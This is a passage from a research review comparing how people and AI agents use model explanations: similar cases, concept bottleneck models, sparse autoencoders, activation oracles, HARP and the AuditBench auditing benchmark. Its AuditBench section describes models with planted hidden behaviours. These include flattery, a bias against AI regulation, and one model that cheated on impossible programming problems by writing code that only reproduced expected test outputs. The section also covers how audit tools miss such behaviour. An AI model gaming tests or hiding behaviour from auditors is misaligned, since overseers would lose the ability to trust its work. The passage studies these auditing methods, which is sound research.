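| All cases | 81, then 78 | 86, then 84 |
| AI right | 84, then 88 | 87, then 88 |
| AI wrong | 79, then 68 | 86, then 79 |

The AI's errors lowered the therapists' scores by 11 points without the introduction and by 7 with it. Lee and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign that seeing similar patients reduced overreliance. But the therapists had also scored higher on their own in that condition, so the two drops are difficult to compare. The AI's help lowered overall scores in both conditions.

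Therapists made good decisions about equally often with and without the introduction. They accepted correct answers or rejected wrong ones 89.6% of the time after the introduction and 88.9% of the time without it, a difference of about one decision in 140. (The article's discussion gives the difference as 2.7 points, but its table gives 0.7.) They did work faster after the introduction, taking 45 seconds per case instead of 60. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the neighbours were shown with information about the AI's performance, and here they were also shown in addition to attribution. The study therefore provides little evidence that the examples themselves improved anyone's judgment.

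### Whether people read explanations

All these comparisons depend on people paying attention to the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, assumed that people would, but their data contradicted this. Online participants predicted which university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again. Some also saw attribution shown as highlights, a bar chart or a written explanation.

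In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. People spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice. They were also taking the task seriously, since those who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took their time. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, although always following the AI would have scored 73%.

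Spending more time with an explanation didn't reliably improve people's judgment. People spent about four times as long on the AI's suggestion when it came with a written explanation as when it didn't, and they were more likely to change their minds. But the written explanations didn't help people with no experience of AI tell good suggestions from bad. Those who read one switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

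Spillner and colleagues didn't test similar cases. People can take in four photographs at a glance, so they may be less likely to skip them than a paragraph of text. Two full biographies take much longer to read. Chen and colleagues had their participants think aloud, and warn that people who don't may engage less with explanations. Morrison and colleagues made people click a button to reveal each explanation, which ensured that they opened it, though they may not have studied it.

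Paying too little attention to an explanation is most dangerous when the person and the AI make the same mistake. In Chen and colleagues' study, similar cases helped people correct these shared errors in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 3 of 47 for attribution. People who skip the explanation because they already agree with the AI would lose this benefit.

The table below covers the studies that describe their neighbours in enough detail to compare.

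| Study | Source of neighbours | Information added | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow and colleagues | Four nearest on a flat map of network features | None in writing, but the class was usually visible | Picture only | 14.3 against 12.8 of 20 predictions correct; own labelling fell to about 93% |
| Chen and colleagues | Two nearest training cases, measured on the inputs | True answers and the AI's answers | Attribution | 71.1% against 60.6% on income; 71.2% against 64.4% on professions |
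| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | Three nearest in the last convolutional layer, all from the predicted class | None about past errors | Confidence score only | 76.1% against 72.4% on general photographs; 57.2% against 61.7% on dogs |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2023 | Nearest picture from each of five likely classes | Pictures of the alternatives | Five neighbours from the chosen class | 64.6% against 54.6%; more errors caught, but more correct answers rejected |
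| Wang and Yin | One case from the predicted class and one from another | None about errors, since the AI was right about every case shown | Attribution | Less appropriate reliance with similar cases |
| Lee and colleagues | Five nearest on a map of early network representations | The AI's performance and therapists' agreement | Attribution without similar patients | 89.6% against 88.9% good decisions |

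## Experiments in which people judge a model's output with named concepts

A model can support its answer with a list of properties it detected in the input, rather than with similar cases. Researchers call these properties concepts. For a photograph of a sparrow, one concept might be a striped chest, and a reviewer can check the photograph to see whether the chest is striped. Most experiments of this kind use models that must first produce such a list and then derive their answer from it.

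### Models that answer through concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its usual name. The model has two parts:

concepts = g(input)

answer = f(concepts)

The first part, g, is a network that estimates how strongly each concept is present. The second part, f, uses only those estimates and is often just a weighted sum of them. People choose the concepts in advance and label the training data with them. One of Koh and colleagues' models graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and another identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts.

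A user who disagrees with an estimate can change it, and f then recalculates the answer. Suppose a model has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using six equally weighted concepts, each with an estimate from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). The numbers here are invented.

| Typical of Savannah sparrows | Estimate | Typical of Le Conte's sparrows | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crested head | 0.3 | Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.4 |
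| White throat | 0.6 | Warm-coloured chest | −0.3 |
| Striped chest | −0.5 | Plain sides | 0.5 |

The estimates add up to 0.4 for Savannah and 0.6 for Le Conte's, so the model answers "Le Conte's". If a user sees stripes and sets "striped chest" to 1, the Savannah total rises to 1.9 and the answer changes.

Koh and colleagues tested how much corrections help by having a program, rather than real users, replace the model's estimates with the true values. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-step scale of severity. They acknowledge that their similar results for birds are optimistic, because real experts sometimes misjudge concepts.

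### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people know this task well, but concepts like "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion. In the other, 342 people told two kinds of sparrow apart, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to see.

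Each model used six concepts. Participants judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and never learned whether their own answers were correct. The table shows how often each group was right.

| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could edit | 83% | 83% |

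Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 80%, so even the best groups gained little from using their own judgment.

With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. Concepts also helped people catch the model's errors. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

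With sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than those who saw only the model's answer. Their advantage came from birds that the model got right, on which people scored 90% with fixed concepts, 89% with editable ones and 74% working alone. The overall averages imply that on birds the model got wrong, people working alone were right about 70% of the time and people with fixed concepts only about half the time. This difference narrowly missed significance, but it doesn't suggest that the concepts protected people from the model's mistakes.

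All participants in the sparrow study first saw three example photographs of each species. The study therefore measured what concepts add to a few examples, not whether concepts can replace examples. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Two-thirds of those failures were in the group working alone, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually careful. If so, the model helped more than the table shows.

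### Correcting concepts by hand

People edited wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%. But in each study, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

Editing made no measurable difference to accuracy on emails. In the sparrow study, the 56 people who edited at least once were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The 30 who never edited must have averaged about 77%.

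The 86% doesn't show that editing would help everyone, because participants chose whether to edit. Those who did may have been more motivated, and might have done better with any kind of help. The group that saw only the answer included both motivated and unmotivated people, so the comparison is unfair.

Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because leaving out the people who never edited didn't bring a comparable improvement in the email study. Their regression results weaken this argument. Leaving those people out raised the estimated odds of a correct answer, relative to people working alone, from 1.98 to 2.69 in the sparrow study and from 1.65 to 2.04 in the email study.

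Editors were more accurate on birds for which they edited a concept than on other birds. This is better evidence because differences in motivation between people can't easily explain it. But they may have chosen to edit when the bird's features were easiest to see. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to check every concept before answering.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, also found more benefit from seeing concepts than from editing them. They had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Seeing them raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Of the 52 people who could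 edit concepts, 23 did, with no significant gain in accuracy. Each group had only 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a second study by Furby and colleagues, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged photographs of skin conditions. They made 93 edits to the list of concepts, but only 14 changed the model's answer. Edits often made the list more accurate without improving the answer, unlike in Koh and colleagues' simulation. The doctors may have corrected the concepts they considered important, which were not always the ones that affected the model's answer.

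The doctors initially agreed with the model on 65.6% of the images where they edited a concept and 81.8% of the others. The model was right on 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the doctors trust the model to the right degree, but the doctors may have edited concepts because they already disagreed with the model.

### When a listed concept is wrong

A model can give the right answer even when its list of concepts contains an error. Suppose it correctly identifies a Savannah sparrow from the white throat and striped chest, but its list omits an obvious crest. A reviewer who notices this may reasonably wonder what else is missing and reject the answer. If the reviewer can edit the list, they can add the crest and see that the answer stays the same.

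Bogani and colleagues found some evidence for this in the sparrow study. They looked only at birds the model had identified correctly, and counted the wrong concepts on each list. With fixed concepts, each additional error lowered people's estimated odds of answering correctly by 28%. With editable concepts, the odds rose slightly. The difference between the two trends was significant, but neither was significant by itself. No list had more than two errors, and they call the analysis exploratory, so the effect needs a proper test.

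Some of these errors probably came from the names, which Bogani and colleagues had changed to make them easier for participants to understand. The detector called "crested head" had learned from photographs labelled "brown crown", so a participant who looked for a crest was checking for something the model had never learned to detect. In a set of test photographs, that detector responded to only 9 of 30 Savannah sparrows. The detector called "warm-coloured eyebrow" had learned from labels for the nape, the back of the neck.

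Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people classified architectural styles with the help of an AI that explained its answers in words. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they used the AI and when they later worked without it.

### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). That study explained an ordinary network that classifies scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The researchers scored each class with a weighted sum of concepts, chosen to match the network's answers. One explanation for "bedroom" had 37 concepts, including a bed, with a weight of +4.2, and a coffee table, with a weight of −1.5.

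In an experiment with 125 people, participants with these explanations marked which concepts they could see in each photograph.

| Concepts in the explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

When participants could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend no more than 32. That limit reflects how many concepts people will tolerate rather than how many they can identify reliably, since they missed over a quarter of the concepts even with eight. Koh and colleagues' bird model, with 112 concepts, far exceeds the limit, as does the full list of sparse autoencoder features active on a typical token, which can run to hundreds.

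Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts were often harder for a network to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale where 100% is perfect, typical scores were 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The five most important concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to detect than the bathroom itself. The network therefore probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding the toilet, and the explanation may only describe what bathrooms usually contain.

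The names also depended on the pictures used to find them. When the researchers labelled 123 of the network's units with two collections of pictures, 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

### Concepts compared with examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues also directly compared concepts with examples. Instead of concepts, one group saw ten photographs that the network had assigned to each class. All groups predicted which of four classes the network would choose for a new photograph. They were right 64.8% of the time with eight concepts and 60.0% with examples, compared with 25% for guessing. People with examples took only 11.6 seconds per photograph.

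Although the test favoured concepts, they did little better than examples, and individual scores varied so much that the gap could easily be due to chance. The 64.8% for the concept groups is the score of a formula that used the concepts people had marked, while people with examples had to make the prediction themselves. The researchers had also chosen photographs on which the formula would always be right if people recognised every concept correctly.

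People can also struggle to work out a concept from examples alone. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI explained each judgment with a set of similar, unnamed picture snippets. For a scene with children playing football beside the tracks, an ideal set might show children playing different games beside tracks, since the tracks matter more than the game.

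Participants noticed when the snippets showed the wrong position relative to the tracks. But they rated the AI no higher for snippets that showed varied actions in the right place than for snippets that consistently showed the wrong action. A name such as "people close to the tracks" might have made clear what the varied snippets had in common. However, Müller measured how people rated the AI, not whether they could predict its behaviour or catch its mistakes.

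How well people recognise a concept from examples also depends on the method researchers used to find the concept. In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), 58 people saw a photograph with one part highlighted and chose which of five sets of example pictures showed the same concept. They were right 72% of the time with the new method, and 58% and 34% with two older ones. So an experiment that compared names with examples from the weakest method could make names look much better than they are.

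Some explanations combine examples with a written description. The questionnaire in *LLEXICORP* (2025) presents each concept from an image classifier as a set of pictures with a written description. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a similar test for text, in which people rated concepts using three top-activating examples and a summary. When people rate the examples and description together, we can't tell which one helped.

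In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) build a model that uses both stored examples and named concepts. It cuts an image into parts, matches each part to a stored picture fragment, and assigns that part the concepts listed for the fragment. If only two fragments have the concept "red", the model by definition calls something red when it looks like one of those two. A user can correct a wrong concept in the table of fragments or delete a misleading fragment, which fixes the same mistake in every later image.

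This design might have exposed the problem with "crested head", because a user would have seen fragments of brown heads without crests. An experiment would still have to show that users notice such mismatches, especially in a long table. Colamonaco and colleagues report that the design's predictions are about as accurate as those of other concept bottleneck models.

### From designed concepts to discovered features

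The results for bottleneck models carry over only partly to the features that researchers find in an ordinary network. In a bottleneck model, people choose and name the concepts before training, and the model is built to compute its answer from its estimates of those concepts. When researchers instead find a feature after training, their label for it may be wrong, and the network may not use the feature for the answer in question.

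Even in a bottleneck model, only the second guarantee is firm. Colamonaco and colleagues point out that a concept called "has stripes" may respond to the background instead. The estimates can also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem known as leakage. For example, if the estimate for "white throat" is always slightly higher in photographs taken on grass, f can use that estimate to detect grass. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite a study in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy.

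Leakage can make a model's output worse when people correct its concept estimates. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with much more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the concepts. When they replaced its concept estimates with the true values, its grades became slightly less accurate, apparently because the estimates had come to represent something other than the concepts they were named after.

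Koh and colleagues also tried to read the same bird concepts from the activations of an ordinary network that had never trained on them, and the error rate was 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. They add that even an accurate reading doesn't show how to change that concept without changing others, so a user can't simply switch it off and see whether the answer changes.

De Santis and colleagues try to combine the benefits of both approaches. They train a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier and have a language model label its features. Because these labels may be wrong, the language model then marks whether each named concept is present in up to 1,000 images. They train a new bottleneck model on those marks instead of using the features directly as the bottleneck. They also limit how many concepts contribute to each decision, which reduces leakage.

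The new model's answers depend on its named concepts, which a user can correct. But it may give the same answer as the original classifier for different reasons. A hospital could replace the original with the new model, but an auditor who has to judge the original can treat the new model's concepts only as hypotheses about how the original reaches its answers.

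## Tests in which an AI system does the investigating

An auditor judging an existing network can give the work to an AI agent, which can read far more passages and labels than a person can. The most direct test of how much an agent can learn from stored activations comes from Balasubramanian and Feizi, who compared their system, HARP, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and an activation oracle, both of which need training. Despite the title of their paper, *Retrieval is Enough*, HARP didn't retrieve anything in several of the tests.

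### How HARP investigates an activation

HARP is a language model, GPT-4o-mini, with a set of tools. It has no access to the text that produced the activation and can study the activation only through the tools. To find the main concepts, it reads about ten of the closest passages in its store, turns a theme they share into a direction, removes that direction from the activation and searches again. It accepts the theme if the new passages don't contain it.

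This checks the direction but not the label HARP gives it. HARP builds the direction from the passages it has just read, so removing the direction will tend to lower those passages in the ranking even if the label is wrong. If HARP mislabeled song lyrics as poetry, the lyrics would still disappear from the next search.

HARP also has to return a fixed number of concepts. If a concept keeps failing the check, HARP's instructions are to keep the best version and move on. An auditor can't tell from the final list alone which concepts passed, but HARP also returns a record of its searches and reasoning.

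### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model they want to study. They leave a placeholder in the question and, at an early layer, add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

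h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, v shrinks to a quarter of its length before the addition. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length.

The training data consists of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a chatbot is following, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and questions about which words come just before or after the activation.

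An oracle gives the auditor only an answer, without examples or a list of features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrong, and that it doesn't express uncertainty because they didn't train it to. With HARP, an auditor who doubts an answer can at least read the passages it was based on.

### The results

Balasubramanian and Feizi ran all their tests on Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, or on versions of it with further training.

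| Test | HARP | Oracle | SAE | What HARP used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | Sentences it wrote itself |
| The same, against similar texts only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | Sentences it wrote itself |
| Recovering a hidden word | 73% | 80% | 51% | One search of the store |
| Recovering the user's hidden gender | 94% | 91% | 72% | Sentences it wrote itself |

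AUC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In another test, which did use the full search loop, each method had to name the five main concepts in summaries of bills before Congress and in short Wikipedia passages. HARP did best on both sets of texts, whether the judge compared its concepts with the document or with concepts that people had written down. Balasubramanian and Feizi report a 1.6- to 1.9-fold gain in coverage, meaning how many of the main concepts a list captured. Of the oracle's later concepts, 24% for the bills and 31% for Wikipedia were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with less than about 10% for the other methods.

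The researchers measured HARP's score on the bills after adding legal texts to its store, so HARP got a second attempt that the other methods didn't.

HARP's instructions for this test also included examples of the kind of concept to return, such as "Politics and Government" and "Castles", and told it to stay close to them. This probably helped it match the concepts that people had written.

Using one average activation for each passage may have hurt the SAE's results. Suppose a feature scores 6 on one token in ten and −1 on the others, before the encoder sets negative values to zero. Its score on the average activation is −0.3, so it doesn't appear. If the researchers had encoded each token separately and then averaged the strengths, its strength would have been 0.6. Retrieval has no such cutoff, so a topic that comes up only occasionally can still affect the ranking.

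### Ten passages against twenty labels

The hidden-word test is the clearest test of retrieved examples. It uses 20 versions of Gemma 2, each of which hints at one secret word, such as "moon" or "clock", without stating it. For each of ten requests for a hint, the researchers took one activation just before the model replied. HARP searched once, read ten passages and guessed the word. For the SAE, another language model read the labels of 20 active features and guessed the word.

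This is close to the direct comparison of examples and labels that the human studies lack, and examples did better, 73% to 51%. The secret word isn't in the request, so a method can't succeed just by recovering the text around the activation.

The comparison still isn't entirely fair. GPT-4o-mini read the passages, while GPT-5-nano read the labels. The two methods also used slightly different tokens from the start of the model's reply. The SAE was trained on the base model, before that model was trained as a chatbot, and Kissane and colleagues' results on refusals suggest that an SAE trained on chat data might have had more useful features. A better experiment would have the same model read either the passages or the labels for the same activation.

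The level of the scores also depends heavily on the set-up. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, the oracle recovered the word only 21% of the time, and the best earlier method that looks inside the model did so 4% of the time. They gave the oracle the activations for the whole request, although they found that a single token could work better. Balasubramanian and Feizi also counted related words as correct, such as "music" for "song", which is lenient if an auditor needs the exact word.

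They argue that because one search recovers most of the oracle's performance, the oracle's advantage must come largely from retrieval. But two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. HARP matched or beat the oracle on "blue", "book", "moon" and "rock" but did worse on average, so the two methods don't always succeed and fail on the same words. They also write in the abstract that HARP outperforms the oracle at eliciting secrets, which is true for gender but not for words. Averaged over the two tests, the oracle scored 85.5% and HARP 83.5%.

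### Tests that didn't use the store

To detect a concept, HARP wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept. For gender, one pair was "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he". HARP ran the sentences through the model, averaged the activations for each side of the pairs and subtracted one average from the other. It then measured how far a new activation pointed in the resulting direction.

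Researchers used this method, called difference in means, long before HARP. The results show that a language model can write good contrasting sentences and that the model under study represents many concepts roughly as directions. They aren't evidence that stored examples help an investigator, because HARP didn't search for any. The gender test also relied on subtracting the original model's activations from those of the version with the secret, and an outside auditor may not have the original.

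HARP's largest lead over the oracle in detection was on similar texts that lacked the concept, such as computer code that handles data but never mentions the JSON format. The 768 test texts included only about 48 of these, or two to eight for each concept. If a concept has four such texts, ranking one of them above all the true cases instead of below them lowers that concept's AUC by 0.25 and the average over ten concepts by 0.025. HARP's lead of 0.10 could therefore depend on how a few texts were ranked.

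The oracle was also at a disadvantage because it got one average activation for the whole text, while HARP and the SAE scored every token and kept the highest score. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that more activations can help a lot. When they asked an oracle why a model was about to change its mind, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50.

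### Was the SAE baseline fair?

The detection test came from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and Arora (2025). Each concept is the label of an SAE feature, and the test texts either fit that label or don't. Balasubramanian and Feizi scored the SAE on each concept using the feature the label belonged to, which they described as an ideal setting for the SAE.

It is ideal only if the label is right. The feature described earlier that responded to "Hates" in film titles was labelled "third-person singular verbs". It would do badly on texts full of ordinary verbs, while HARP, which built its direction from the words of the label, could do well. So the SAE's 0.704 mainly measures how well the features match their labels. That matters to an auditor who has only the labels, but the score is weaker evidence of what the dictionary contains.

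Wu and Arora's own results for the same model and layer support this reading.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.659 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.907 |
| Difference in means from labelled texts | 0.921 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 0.912 |

Choosing a feature by its behaviour rather than its label closed nearly all the gap. A fairer test would have used the same 25 pairs of sentences that HARP wrote to choose the SAE feature. Word counts also scored very well, so most of these concepts were probably easy to detect from the text alone. HARP's 0.892 isn't strictly comparable with these figures, because it covers only ten concepts.

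Balasubramanian and Feizi also used the directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. A language model gave each result three ratings from 0 to 2, for relevance to the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The researchers combined these into a score that is 0 if any rating is 0. HARP scored 0.20, which is ten times the SAE's 0.02 but still poor out of 2. Wu and Arora had reported 0.140 for SAE steering, so the SAE's score also varies a lot between set-ups.

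No one seems to have published a reply to HARP yet, but other researchers have defended SAEs against similar results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing better features closes most of the gap with simpler methods, and that a feature's influence on the output is a better guide for choosing than the texts that activate it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the usual labels with tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They matched a tag to a feature when the feature was active mainly on posts with that tag. With these labels, SAE features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but not as well as asking the model to include the topic.

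That success covers only selected features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches for each site. An auditor can't limit an investigation to concepts that have good features. But the result suggests that bad labels account for much of the SAE's poor record.

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs differently, arguing that the negative results come from tasks where people name the concept in advance, and that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of. This argument fits the detection and steering tests, but it doesn't explain the hidden-word test or the search for a passage's main concepts, where the task was to find something unknown and the SAE still did worse than HARP.

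### Recovering the text instead of the model's state

When a method correctly names the topic of a passage, an auditor could often have done the same by reading the passage. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this problem text inversion, because the method reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and uses that text to answer. They warn that it can affect any technique that reads activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many of the activation oracle's apparent successes to text inversion.

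In one of their tests, a model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact. The researchers gave the oracle the model's activations from stretches of text that were identical in both cases, such as "No, because it's a", and asked whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, so it seems to have responded to the words rather than to the difference in the information the model had.

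The oracle's answers were also often vague. Of those it gave to 77 questions about a model's reasoning, 49.4% were generic. Others were specific but wrong. One answer described the model as considering the letters in "BANANA" when it was working out how to arrange plates.

As a test of oversight, HARP's concept-discovery test has the same weakness. A search that returns passages on the original text's topic has in effect recovered that topic, which anyone with the text already knows. The test shows that activations preserve topics and that HARP names them well. Running HARP on the incomplete puzzles would be more informative, because it would have to retrieve different passages even though the input words were the same.

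Bauer and colleagues, who include one of the critics and the lead author of the original oracle study, accept most of these complaints but think better training can help. Their new oracle raised the average score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and its answers contained fewer invented details.

They also suggest that the critics underestimated how well oracles detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On one such task, the original oracle usually answered "No", which gave it an accuracy of 50%, but scoring it by its relative confidence in "Yes" gave an AUC of 0.83. This may not settle the dispute, because Jakkli and colleagues had already measured AUCs and found values of about 0.55 to 0.60. If they calculated these from plain yes-or-no answers, they would have underestimated the oracles. Otherwise, the two tests must have differed in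 some other way.

Bauer and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep its answer only if at least eight replies agree. On hidden words, a single reply was right 46.6% of the time. The agreement rule kept an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. In 1,000 cases, an auditor using the rule would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and no answer for the rest, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong from single replies.

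### When good evidence doesn't help the agent

In HARP's tests, the agent always knew what kind of answer to look for, but real audits are more open-ended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against regulating AI. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to a model and in most conditions had one extra tool. It then listed ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

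The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Labelled SAE features added little for any group of models, even though the researchers had tried to make them easy to use by collecting the strongest ones from 50 general questions and discarding tokens where the labels had no common theme. Activation oracles helped more, beating ordinary conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours, but the most successful tools didn't use the model's internals.

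The clear exception for SAEs was one of the models with a bias against AI regulation, on which they raised the number of successful investigations from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific policies, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Several other tools did better on this model, so the useful information wasn't unique to the SAE.

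Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. Agents may not use a tool enough, may follow misleading results instead of more promising leads, or may see the right evidence but fail to work out what it means.

One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test outputs. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the label described only the subject, not what the model did with it. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

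None of the tools in AuditBench searched stored activations, so we don't know whether retrieved passages would have helped more. A passage in which someone fakes a test result might have suggested cheating more directly than a label about formats, but ten assorted passages about programming might equally have been another distraction. HARP's success with hidden words doesn't settle this, because its instructions stated that there was a secret word and that the passages would probably share a theme related to it.

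### From AI investigators to people

A person could do some of HARP's work but not all of it. To find and check five concepts for one activation, HARP needs at least six searches, which means reading about 60 passages of up to 200 characters each. That is roughly 2,000 words, or nine minutes' reading. Doing this for 200 bills and 200 Wikipedia passages would take a person about 60 hours, not counting the time to choose passages and build directions. A person who sees only the first five passages has much less evidence than HARP, so HARP's results on this task don't show how well that person would do.

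AI and human readers may also make different mistakes. In the baseball study, seeing neighbours made people worse at labelling pictures they could otherwise judge easily. Nobody seems to have checked whether language models have the same problem. A language model may notice connections between passages that most people would miss, since it learned from text similar to what the model under study learned from.

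But AI agents, like people, sometimes neglect the help they are given. Agents in AuditBench never used one of their tools in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and many participants in Spillner and colleagues' study barely looked at the AI's explanations. In both cases, an explanation that would have helped a careful reader made little difference. The agents may improve faster than people. HARP and AuditBench both used small, cheap models as investigators, well behind the best available by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

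Language models also scored most of the results, and they don't always agree with people. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the AI judge gave several texts a topic score of 0 even though they matched the intended topic. In a small trial, Danish students gave some aspects of the texts higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, though the researchers found no clear sign that this favoured one steering method over another. The hidden-word and gender tests are less prone to this problem because they have known answers, although an AI judge still decided which related words to accept.

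Direct comparisons of human and AI investigators are rare. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a planted objective in a language model. The teams had several tools and studied only one model, so their success rate can't be compared with the agents' 35.5%. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, which is a large part of why researchers use agents.

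The hidden-word test would be easy to repeat with people. Ten passages come to about 350 words and take a minute and a half to read, so reading the passages for all 200 activations would take one person about five hours. Researchers could give some people the passages, others the 20 labels and others both, then ask everyone to name the secret word. Each of the 20 secret words appears in ten of the activations, so the researchers would have to make sure nobody saw the same word twice.
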